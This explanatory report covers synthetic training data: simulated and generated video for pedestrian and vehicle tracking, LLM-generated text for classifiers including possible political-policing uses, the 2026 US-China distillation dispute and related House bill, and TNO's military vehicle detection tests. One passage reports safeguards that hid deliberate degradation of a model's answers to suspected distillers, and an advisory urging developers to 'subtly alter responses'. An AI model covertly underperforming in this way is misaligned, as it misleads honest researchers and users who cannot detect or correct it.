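Face recognition and re-identification match pictures taken at different times, whereas a tracker follows each person or vehicle through one continuous video. Training video that marks each of them with a box and an identity number is scarce. MOT17, a standard collection of street scenes for pedestrian tracking, has about 11,000 frames, or roughly seven minutes at 25 frames a second, and people had to draw and number its 292,733 boxes. Filming the public also raises the same consent problem as collecting faces. DukeMTMC, the camera-network collection used in re-identification tests, went offline over privacy concerns.

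Video made in a simulator needs no separate labelling. For the 25,000 tracking videos in *MolmoPoint*, researchers moved 3D objects along set paths in Blender, an animation program that numbers every object and can record exactly which pixels each one covers in each frame. An object keeps its number even if it leaves the picture and returns. A video generator keeps no such record, so its user can either run an existing tracker over the video and accept whatever labels it produces, or make the generator follow labels that already exist.

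### What the tracking scores measure

The oldest common score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), counts three kinds of error:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false boxes + identity switches) / true boxes

An identity switch happens when the tracker gives an object a new number partway through a video. One tracker trained on simulated video missed 20,386 of 53,890 true boxes, drew 3,601 false ones and made 666 switches. MOTA counts these errors equally, so the tracker scored 1 − 24,653/53,890 = 0.543, usually written as 54.3. The switches lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Equal weighting suits someone counting pedestrians, but a switch is the worst of the three errors for someone who wants to know where one pedestrian went.

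IDF1 puts more weight on identity. It pairs each real person with one track for the whole video and counts only the boxes on that track as correct. HOTA, the usual score today, combines detection accuracy (DetA) and association accuracy (AssA), which measures how well one object's boxes stay together:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

A tracker with a DetA of 0.81 and an AssA of 0.25 has a HOTA of 0.45, so identity errors lower the score even when detection is good. According to *PanoPed* (2026), HOTA is averaged over 19 overlap thresholds, while IDF1 uses a single threshold of 0.5. Driving researchers mostly report AMOTA, which *WorldLens* (2025) describes as combining precision, recall and association over a range of recall levels.

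### Pedestrians from a video game

*MOTSynth* (2021) used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to simulate footage of pedestrians. It placed cameras around the game's city, sent crowds along planned routes, and randomised clothes, hair, bags, weather and time of day. After 16 hours of manual work, the game rendered 768 clips with 1.4 million frames, 9,519 distinct pedestrians and 40.8 million bounding boxes, about 140 times as many boxes as MOT17.

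The researchers trained a tracker called CenterTrack on this footage and tested it on half of the MOT17 training video. They compared it with versions trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of real crowd photographs, or on the other half of the MOT17 video alone.

| First training | Then trained on MOT17 video? | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdHuman photographs | no | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Game footage | no | 54.3 | 57.7 |
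| None | yes | 60.7 | 62.7 |
| CrowdHuman photographs | yes | 66.1 | 64.2 |
| Game footage | yes | 67.9 | 66.5 |

Pretraining a tracker on game footage worked better than pretraining it on real photographs, but a tracker trained only on game footage did worse than one trained on a few minutes of real video. The test favored the tracker trained on real video, because CenterTrack uses one half of each clip for training and the other for testing, so that tracker had already seen the same streets.

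On the separate MOT17 test set, CenterTrack trained on game footage and then on MOT17 reached a MOTA of 65.1, against 61.5 for the original CenterTrack, which was trained on real images. But its IDF1 was lower, at 57.9 against 59.6, and it made 4,377 identity switches against 2,583. Another tracker, Tracktor, scored higher on both MOTA and IDF1 when trained only on game footage than its original version, which was trained on real images. However, Tracktor learns from separate frames and needs no training on sequences, so it gained from better detection and not from better examples of movement. *MOTSynth* concludes that simulation can replace real data for tracking, but its results support this better for detecting pedestrians than for telling them apart.

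On MOT20, a benchmark of very crowded scenes, Tracktor scored a MOTA of 43.7 when trained on game footage and 52.6 when trained on real data. The game clips averaged about 30 people per frame. Varying people's appearance also helped. One detector's average precision on MOT17 rose from 53.2 to 63.0 when its training data reused the scenes of an older game-made collection but with more variety in how people looked.

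Simulated video has since become common training data. *Go-with-the-Track* (2026) notes that trackers that follow single points instead of whole objects learn mostly from synthetic data. *PanoPed* trains pedestrian trackers on 44 simulated panoramic sequences and tests them on three real videos. It advises against treating training on real video alone as a separate benchmark, because three labelled videos are too few.

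### Objects that change, vanish or move impossibly

Generated video has faults that rendered scenes do not, and the most damaging for tracking is identity drift, in which an object slowly turns into a different one. *ConsisDrive* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) shows one driving-video generator turning a bus into a truck and another turning a black car red. If both versions of the car have the same identity number in the training labels, the tracker learns that a black car and a red car may be the same vehicle. Face recognisers learn from similarly wrong labels when images of one invented person show different faces.

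Yang and Zhang trace the drift partly to attention, the step in which a generator relates each patch of the video to the others, so patches of one car can pick up colour from a neighbouring car. The training objective also weights every patch equally, so sky and buildings dominate and small pedestrians blur. To correct both problems, they let patches exchange information only along the path of the same object, and for part of the training they scored the generator only on the objects.

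Generated data can also contain labels for objects that are missing from the picture. In *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent planned which objects to insert in driving scenes. When it planned every edit at once and got no feedback, 117 of its 1,248 attempted insertions left the target area of the picture unchanged, yet the software accepted them. Training on these images would have taught a detector to find objects in empty stretches of road.

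Training on impossible motion harms trackers that predict where an object will be in the next frame. A generator that follows bounding boxes recorded from real traffic largely avoids this problem. One that works from a prompt or a single photograph has no recorded paths to follow, and its user must also extract the objects' paths from the video afterwards. *Can Image-To-Video Models Simulate Pedestrian Dynamics?* (2025) ran a standard pedestrian tracker on generated street scenes and found that it missed people, partly because they did not look like those in the real footage it was trained on. It detected pedestrians more easily in video from better-looking generators. A tracker therefore labels generated video least reliably where the video is least realistic. The same problem affects *WorldLens*, which measures the consistency of generated driving scenes with a tracker trained on real video.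 A low score may reflect strange-looking cars as well as drifting ones.

Generated video can need a lot of checking before it is used for tracking. *DreamTraj* (2026), which concerns the paths of objects that people handle, produced 2,063 usable generated clips, but it needed several other models to recover each object's path and a person to screen every result. Even then, the researchers kept the generated clips separate from the real ones and did not rely on their paths as ground truth.

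### Generated video against a fair baseline

Most researchers who want to train trackers therefore make the generator follow existing labels. *TrackDiffusion* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fed the boxes and identity numbers from the MOT17 training video to a generator, which produced new footage with the same movements. Adding this footage raised a tracker's HOTA from 56.3 to 57.5. Adding footage from a simpler generator, without the parts that keep each object consistent, lowered HOTA to 54.3, which is worse than using no generated video.

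Yang and Zhang report a far larger gain on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes filmed by six cameras. Adding their generated video to the real training set raised AMOTA from 28.9 to 49.8 and cut identity switches from 687 to 525. Without the restriction that ties patches to one object's path, there were 1,074 switches. The size of the AMOTA gain needs independent confirmation, because the tracker's average position error (AMOTP) improved only from 1.419 to 1.350. In other researchers' work with the same tracker design and dataset, runs with errors near 1.35 had an AMOTA of 31 to 34.

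Those runs come from *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which found a flaw in earlier comparisons. Developers of driving-video generators had usually trained a system on generated video and then on real video, and compared it with one trained once on real video. The first system therefore trained for twice as long. The team, from Peking University and the carmaker Xiaomi, doubled the baseline's training as well. AMOTA for real video alone rose from 30.1 to 34.1, above the 33.7 scored by two earlier generators' methods, so those methods' apparent benefit had come from the extra training.

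Zeng and colleagues also tested their own method in a way that comes close to comparing a generator with simulation. They placed 3D models of vehicles and other objects into real driving clips, so they knew each object's exact position. In one version they pasted the rendered object into the picture, and in the other a generator redrew the whole scene around it, adding shadows and reflections. They added only 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones and measured AMOTA at higher resolution.

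| Training video | Normal training | Twice as long | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 32.8 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| Real, plus scenes with pasted 3D objects | 36.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Real, plus the same kind of scenes redrawn by a generator | 37.9 | 42.6 | 43.5 |

The redrawn scenes added 5.1 points over the real-only baseline after normal training and 2.2 after the longest. They added between 0.4 and 1.4 points over plain pasting, differences small enough that they could change with another random start. Anyone with 3D models and labelled video could therefore have got most of the gain seen after a short training run without redrawing the scenes, although generators had also helped to make the 3D models. The method's developers ran the test themselves.

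### World models as a source of data

A world model is a generator that predicts how a scene will develop, often in response to actions such as steering or gripping. NVIDIA offers its Cosmos family of open models partly as a source of training data for cars and robots. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report on the version released that June, lists synthetic data generation as a near-term use and proposes whole training environments for the long term.

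In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) use an earlier Cosmos model to turn simulated scenes into realistic driving footage. They first adapted the model to driving with about 20,000 hours of NVIDIA's own footage. To make a clip, their software draws lane lines, road edges, traffic signs and a 3D box for every vehicle in a virtual city, then renders this skeleton as a video from the car's camera. The model generates realistic footage that follows the skeleton, and a language model rewrites the prompt to specify rain, snow, fog or night. Another model extends the front view to the other cameras. A vision-language model then checks for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and sudden jumps, and rejects about 3 per cent of the clips. The boxes in the skeleton serve as the labels, and can come from real drives, traffic models or a 3D simulation package. NVIDIA promotes a later version,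 Cosmos Transfer 2.5, for turning simulations into varied, realistic video.

NVIDIA itself measured the benefit of generated video for lane detection, object detection and driving, but did not report a tracking score. Adding generated video raised a 3D detector's average precision from 29.9 to 33.7 with 2,000 real clips, and from 45.9 to 48.9 with 20,000. On Waymo's public driving data, the best gain was 0.9 points. In lane detection, generated video raised the score from 53.2 to 56.6, while simple filters that add artificial rain or fog to real images raised it to 54.8, nearly half that improvement.

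In another experiment, adding generated clips improved a detector trained on 1,000 real clips about as much as a ninefold increase in real data. However, NVIDIA made the generated clips from the labels of other recorded drives, and anyone who has such labels usually has the real video too. The result is more relevant to someone who can create new scenes in a simulator, provided that invented traffic works as well as recorded traffic.

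Other developers report gains from almost nothing to several points. In *Genesis* (2025), generated camera video raised the score of a detector that also used laser scans from 66.87 to 67.09 mAP. Yao and colleagues, at GigaAI and Tsinghua University, report 45.98 mAP with generated video, against 39.82 for real video alone. Their agent looked for scenes where the detector did badly and generated more like them. But it found those scenes in the same validation set that supplied the final score, so the training data was partly tailored to the test. A fairer test would find the weak spots in one set of drives and score the detector on another.

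In robotics, the generated clips show a robot arm carrying out a task, and researchers score them by how often a controller trained on them succeeds. *BWM* (2026) trained the same controller on clips from different world models and tried it 100 times on each of two tasks. The average success rate was 71.5 per cent with real data, 94.5 per cent with *BWM*'s own clips, and between 14 and 58 per cent with clips from six other generators. *DreamGen* (2025) reports a 20.6 per cent success rate across 24 simulated tasks from generated data alone. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) replaced half of 200 real demonstrations with generated ones and tested on a physical robot. The effect depended on the controller and the task, even where the generated clips resembled real ones. Visual quality is therefore weak evidence that generated data is useful for training robots, as it is for still images.

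### A fixed-camera test

There is much less evidence on tracking than on classifying or detecting objects in still images, where researchers have compared many generators across a wide range of training-set sizes. Most of the recent tracking results come from one driving dataset, and the developers of the generators produced nearly all of them. Li and colleagues' gain of 1.2 points on MOT17 is the result closest to surveillance footage, and it dates from 2023. None of these studies compares generated video with full 3D simulation for following people through a fixed camera.

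Researchers could use existing materials to compare game footage with generated video as training data for trackers. The game footage in *MOTSynth* comes with depth maps and object outlines, which Cosmos models accept as conditioning inputs. A team could have a generator redraw each game clip with different weather and surfaces, keeping the game's boxes and identity numbers. It would then train the same tracker on real video alone, real video plus game clips, and real video plus an equal number of redrawn clips. It would repeat this with no real video, ten minutes and several hours, to see whether the answer depends on how much footage a user already has. Every setup would use the same number of training steps and be run from several random starts. The team would also count the redrawn clips it had to discard because a person changed or vanished.

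The test footage should come from real cameras that supplied none of the training video, and the team should report detection accuracy (DetA) and association accuracy (AssA) separately. A rise in DetA alone would mean that the generator had only supplied better images for detecting people, which a still-image generator might do with less compute. A rise in AssA over the game clips would show that generated video improves the tracking of people in ways that simulation does not. If AssA did not rise, a force that wants to track crowds could do about as well with a 2013 video game, and withholding video generators would hinder it little.

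Controls on generated training video would also miss a more direct route, which is to turn the generator itself into a tracker. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a video generator to repaint footage so that each person keeps one colour throughout. The method needs the generator's weights and some labelled video, but no generated data. All the reported experiments took about 85 hours on one data-centre processor. The system is no more accurate than existing trackers and was fine-tuned only on dance videos.

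## Text from language models and the dispute over distillation

Generated text needs much less labelling than generated video, because the request for each message already supplies its label. People use generated text to train narrow models, such as classifiers that sort posts by topic or stance (the side the writer takes) and extractors that pick names and dates out of reports. They also use it to train general models that can do much of what the original language model does. The United States and China are in dispute over this second use.

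### Labelled examples on request

A language model can itself sort posts pasted into it, just as a video generator can be used as a tracker. A separate classifier is still worth building when the posts are numerous or confidential, because it can sort millions of them cheaply on its owner's computers, without any provider seeing them.

In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to write training texts for ten tasks. For film reviews, they told the model to imagine being a reviewer on IMDB and write a positive or negative review, and they regularly asked for something more diverse. They collected 3,000 texts per label. For a second set, they also showed the model a few real texts each time, drawn from a tenth of the real training data, and told it to imitate them without rewriting them.

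The team trained each classifier on either real or generated texts, using the same number of texts in each case, and tested them all on real texts. The table shows the percentage of test texts that classifiers built on RoBERTa, a small language model, labelled correctly in seven of the tasks.

| Task | Real texts | Generated without examples | Generated from real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 94.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
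| Spam in text messages | 98.8 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 89.0 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Emotion in Reddit posts | 92.1 | 78.1 | 87.7 |
| Irony in tweets | 75.5 | 59.1 | 83.7 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 60.9 | 84.0 |
| Sarcasm in news | 92.0 | 54.3 | 63.6 |

Across the ten tasks, training on texts generated without examples lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average compared with training on real texts, and training on texts generated from real examples lowered it by about 6. Irony was the only task on which any generated set beat the real one. To explain the differences between tasks, Li and colleagues had 54 crowd workers compare the tasks in pairs and say which was more objective. Training on generated text worked nearly as well as training on real text for the more objective tasks, such as news topics and spam, but much worse for subjective ones. For sarcasm, a classifier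 trained on texts generated without examples did little better than chance. Even within a task, classifiers trained on generated text did better on the texts that human annotators agreed about.

The classifier's error rate more than doubled on news stories, from 5.4 to 11.4 per cent, and more than tripled on text messages, from 1.2 to 4.1 per cent, although Li and colleagues call the gaps on objective tasks "remarkably small". However, the team kept the training sets equal in size, so the comparison leaves out one attraction of generated text, which is that a user can always generate more.

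These results come from a model now several generations old. Newer models surely write better sarcasm, but they may not write better training data. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues prompted image generators with class names alone, classifiers trained on images from the newest generators were among the worst. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found that the benefit depends on the prompt, the complexity of the task, and the quality, quantity and diversity of the texts. A 2025 survey, *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, still lists more rigorous measures of quality and better targeting of rare cases among the open problems.

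The marginal uplift also depends on the user's alternatives. Someone who already has real posts but no labels can ask a language model to label them, which keeps the slang, misspellings and in-jokes of real writers in the training set. Wholly generated text probably adds most where real posts are missing, as with a new kind of fraud or a language that few people use online. The model has probably seen little of such a language either, though.

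### Moderators, health agencies and political police

Li and colleagues mention detecting toxic language and filtering spam as ordinary uses of text classifiers. The same steps would serve other users. A moderator might ask a language model for 3,000 threats and 3,000 harmless insults. A health agency trying to spot an outbreak early might ask for 3,000 posts by people who have a fever and 3,000 that only mention flu. A political police force might ask for 3,000 posts urging a strike and 3,000 that only complain about pay. These requests differ only in how they describe the labels, and a provider that read them might learn little about their purpose, because a labour historian could ask for the same posts as the police.

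The 2023 results suggest that finding every post that mentions a banned party is the easiest of these jobs. It is close to sorting news by topic, for which generated text was fairly good training data. Finding criticism of a government is harder, especially where people know that officials are reading and so use irony and allusion.

Errors also deter some users less than others. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 calls to strike, and a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of each kind of post. It finds 950 of the calls and wrongly flags 49,950 other posts. A health agency can tolerate such errors because it wants a trend and can correct for a known error rate, and a moderator can hear appeals. A police force may accept them because the harm falls on the people it flags. Poor training data is therefore a weak safeguard against the users who cause the most concern.

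### From a classifier to a competitor

Distilling a general model follows the same steps on a much larger scale, and the resulting model can compete with the original. The American developers in the dispute object to rivals taking outputs without permission, not to the technique itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

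Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went public with their complaints about distillation in February 2026. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The law and policy site Just Security reported that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, aimed mostly at coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek was responsible for just over 150,000. Among other things, it had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can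 guide the training of another model.

Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence", using network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Because it had its own logs, it did not have to find traces of Claude in the finished Chinese models. Outsiders can't inspect those logs, so they have to take much of this on trust.

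The accusation soon became government policy. In April a memo from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described a coordinated Chinese effort to extract American capabilities. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted the memo. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a White House official accused Moonshot in July of building its Kimi K3 model by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable.

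### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The developers had limited who could use their models and from where, but those limits failed.

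The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and made their models significantly faster and cheaper to develop. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from American models. In an interview for Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Representative Pat Harrigan claimed that Chinese companies can follow the American leaders for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending. Such a saving is hard to measure from outside. It would require training the same model without the extracted outputs and comparing the two, the language-model equivalent of a real-only baseline, and only the accused companies are in a position to do that.

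The advisory is persuasive about the scale of the practice but careless in some details. The agencies say DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models took place between late 2024 and mid-2025. Yet the twelve models they list as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek may have used these three for later versions, but the advisory's dates can't all be right. Moonshot's listed sources include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights, so Moonshot did not need to bypass any restrictions to use it. They also include Google's image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the agencies' use of "distillation" covers more than text.

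### China's replies

China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry argued that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. By 18 September China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

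The Commerce Ministry's point about neutrality does not answer the charge, because the Americans agree that the technique is legitimate and object to how the companies got the outputs. The objection to the American developers' own conduct is more awkward for them. As Johnson notes, media organisations, artists and other creators are suing them for training commercial models on their work without permission or payment. A developer that defends its own use of other people's writing as fair is in a weak position to call the use of its model's outputs theft. The cases differ, though, because the developers mostly did not need false accounts to read the open web.

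### What the developers did

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified in its February investigation, but others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that altered the model's answers to make them less useful whenever its software suspected distillation. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised. Anthropic now sends suspect requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see the switch, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026). Visible safeguards may be easier to probe, and may catch more innocent users while Anthropic improves them.

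Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended the tactic that Anthropic had just abandoned, advising developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the outputs would be less useful as training data. They also advised companies to monitor accounts more closely and share more intelligence with each other. A slightly wrong answer is a nuisance to a rival laboratory, but it could ruin an experiment, without anyone noticing, if the software has mistaken an honest researcher for a distiller.

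In October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing the earlier part of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). On its help pages, Anthropic gives a commercial reason and a safety reason, which is that a model trained on Claude's outputs can acquire its abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic warns there that customers may have to adjust software that rewrites earlier turns, for instance to shorten a long conversation, so the defence also affects people who have never distilled a model.

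The defences have had mixed success at best. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards against distillation, and less than two months later the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on it. The safeguards may still have reduced what Moonshot obtained or raised its costs. Comparing the six companies' progress before and after each new measure would give some indication of how well it worked, though they also improve for other reasons.

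### The House bill

Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another AI model. The querying must also get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, and from how their timing fits the development of another model.

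Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to assess which foreign entities had carried out such attacks. It would have to publish their names for up to five years. A committee of government agencies would then vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it, and the president could block their property in the United States.

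Supporters see the bill as a complement to export controls on chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that distilling American models lets China get round those controls, because its companies can copy abilities that they lack the chips to develop. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), extends the controls to remote use of chips and servers but not to the outputs of models. The bill partly addresses a complaint by Khlaaf and colleagues in 2024 that American policy concentrated on computing power and neglected data, although they were worried about personal data rather than commercial secrets.

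The Entity List may not be much of a deterrent. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025, but according to the agencies' advisory, the company had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Zhipu's latest open-weights model as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

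Critics think the definition is too broad, and *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) sets out their objections for Taiwanese readers. Terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often, so a federal sanction could depend on a company's latest wording. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would add protection for open-source development and safety research. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each entity on the list. But the bill as introduced would bar the State Department from disclosing a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission.

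The text supports the criticism that it is too broad. It covers "another AI model" of any kind, and any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack counts as an entity of concern, wherever they live. If a developer forbade all training on its model's outputs, a Canadian team that trained a muskox detector on images from that model could meet the definition. The State Department is unlikely to pursue such a team, but a company could extend the law's reach by editing its terms of use, whether or not a court would enforce them as a contract.

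The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection on 22 April, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at 35 million dollars up to 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. A second House bill, which Harrigan sponsors with George Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance for developers. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Zhou reported that, as of 15 October, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

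### Whom the rules would protect

This is probably the largest attempt so far to police a flow of generated data, and the conditions were unusually good. The models ran on the developers' own computers, so the developers could see every request. They also had a strong commercial reason to look for abuse and the backing of intelligence agencies. Even so, they took months to identify the campaigns and could not reliably stop them.

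Someone generating data for a surveillance system would be much harder to notice. Each of the two-label classifiers in the 2023 experiment needed 6,000 generated texts, a twenty-fifth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and monitoring for industrial volumes would probably miss so few. If the user ran a model with open weights, the developer would have no requests to monitor. A developer also has less reason to look, because a police force that builds a stance classifier does not take its customers. The dispute shows that companies will spend heavily to detect misuse of their outputs when it threatens their business, but this is weak evidence about what they would do to protect people monitored with a classifier.

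Those people could still benefit indirectly if distilled models lack safeguards, because slowing distillation might then delay some tools for surveillance or attack. However, the bill applies according to how a company obtained the outputs, not what it builds with them. It does not cover an American company that trains a classifier to find dissidents, or a foreign one whose contract allows the training. It also would not cover the Dutch team's generated pictures of military vehicles, because the team made them with FLUX.1 [dev], an open-weights model from a German company.

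One detail in the American complaints does concern political control. Anthropic says that one of three things DeepSeek sought from Claude was "censorship-safe alternatives to policy sensitive queries", which could help to train a model to steer its users away from subjects that the Chinese government censors. The bill would not distinguish these requests from requests for politically neutral text such as recipes, and DeepSeek could lawfully have produced the same material with an open model.

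## Military vehicle detection with generated images, 3D simulation and real footage

The House bill would not cover the Dutch team's generated images of military vehicles, but how much this matters depends on what the images add. The team works at TNO, which has photographs, generated images and 3D simulations of the same vehicles. Fokkinga and colleagues compared all three in April 2026, in what is probably the most direct measurement yet of what a generator contributes to a military system.

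### Eight or 24 photographs of each vehicle

The 15 vehicles include Western types, such as the Leopard and Abrams tanks, and Russian or Soviet ones, such as the T-90 tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier, so a detector that confuses two of them may mistake a friend for an enemy. TNO researchers had gathered 959 colour photographs of them from the web for an earlier study. Fokkinga and colleagues kept 449 for testing and trained on either 8 or 24 photographs of each vehicle. They used the same training photographs to fine-tune FLUX.1 [dev], which has a restrictive licence.

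The team then made three synthetic sets, each with 150 images per vehicle. FLUX generated one from written descriptions alone and another guided by outlines of 3D models, and the third came from plain 3D simulation. The table gives mAP50 on the test photographs, averaged over three training runs.

| Training images | 8 photographs per vehicle | 24 photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
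| Generated images only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Photographs and generated images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Photographs and generated images that follow 3D outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Photographs and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Photographs, 3D simulation and generated images | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Photographs, 3D simulation and generated images that follow 3D outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

A detector trained only on the 3D simulation scored 26.6. Generated images alone did much better, but FLUX had learned the vehicles from photographs, so a user without photographs could not have generated the images. A user with eight photographs would have done better to train the detector on them directly. Both kinds of synthetic image are useful here only as a supplement to photographs.

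Adding simulated images to real photographs improved detection more than adding generated images did. The gain from simulation was 14.9 points with eight photographs and 4.8 with 24, compared with 8.0 and 2.8 for generated images. Fokkinga and colleagues attribute the difference to viewpoint. FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to one side even when the description specified another view, while the simulation showed them from every angle. Making FLUX follow the outlines of 3D models corrected this and raised its gain with eight photographs from 8.0 to 13.1 points, but the user must already have the 3D models.

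### The uplift in points and in photographs

The table uses the same scores to show how many points generated images added for users who started with different resources.

| What the user already has | 8 photographs per vehicle | 24 photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | +8.0 | +2.8 |
| Photographs and 3D simulation | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Photographs and 3D simulation, with outlines to guide the generator | +4.9 | +1.4 |

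Generated images helped most when the user had no simulation. With 24 photographs and a simulation, the gain from adding generated images was no larger than the variation between training runs.

Gains in mAP50 can be converted into the number of photographs that would produce the same gain. Going from 8 to 24 photographs of each vehicle raised the score by 20.2 points, or 1.26 points per additional photograph. If the gain is linear, the 8.0 points from generated images are equivalent to 6.3 photographs per vehicle, or about 95 across the 15 vehicles. The fullest mix with eight photographs per vehicle scored 82.7, almost as much as 24 photographs alone, so it replaced nearly 16 photographs per vehicle, or about 240 in all.

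Six photographs is probably an overestimate, because each new photograph tends to add less than the one before. The first few after the eighth would therefore add more than 1.26 points each, so fewer than six would match the generator. If the score rises by 20.2 points each time the number of photographs triples, it reaches 70.9 at 8 × 3^(8.0/20.2) = 12.4 photographs, so the generated images were worth about four photographs. Earlier TNO results with two photographs suggest that the curve flattens even faster.

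The three runs on eight photographs varied by about 3 points, so the true gain could plausibly lie between 4 and 12 points. That range doesn't include variation from the choice of photographs, because the team formed only one set of eight per vehicle.

The study also had more data than it appears to, because Fokkinga and colleagues used ten more photographs of each vehicle to choose the best version of every detector. Someone with only eight photographs would not have these, and anyone who did could train on them instead. On the straight line, ten more photographs would add over 12 points, which is more than the generated images did.

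All these photographs came from the web. For the vehicles in this test, the main alternative to generating images is a longer image search, so the uplift from generated images is the time that search would have taken. Estimating the uplift matters more for a vehicle that few people have photographed, but TNO did not test one.

### What simulation and a different detector can do

TNO had used the same 959 photographs two years earlier, without an image generator. In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker and colleagues, 2024), it trained two older detectors, Mask R-CNN and Grounding DINO, on photographs, on 12,000 simulated images, or on both. It tested them on the same 449 photographs, so the mAP50 scores are comparable with those of 2026.

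| Training images | Mask R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 3D simulation only | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| 2 photographs per vehicle | 38.3 | 26.3 |
| 2 photographs and 3D simulation | 70.1 | 56.6 |
| 8 photographs | 71.3 | 68.1 |
| 8 photographs and 3D simulation | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| 24 photographs | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| 24 photographs and 3D simulation | 89.4 | 94.7 |

Adding simulated images to the training data raised detection scores by about 30 points when there were two photographs of each vehicle, but by no more than 5 points when there were 24. With two photographs, simulation improved Mask R-CNN nearly as much as six more photographs of each vehicle would have. Fokkinga and colleagues did not test generated images with fewer than eight photographs, which would best represent a rare vehicle.

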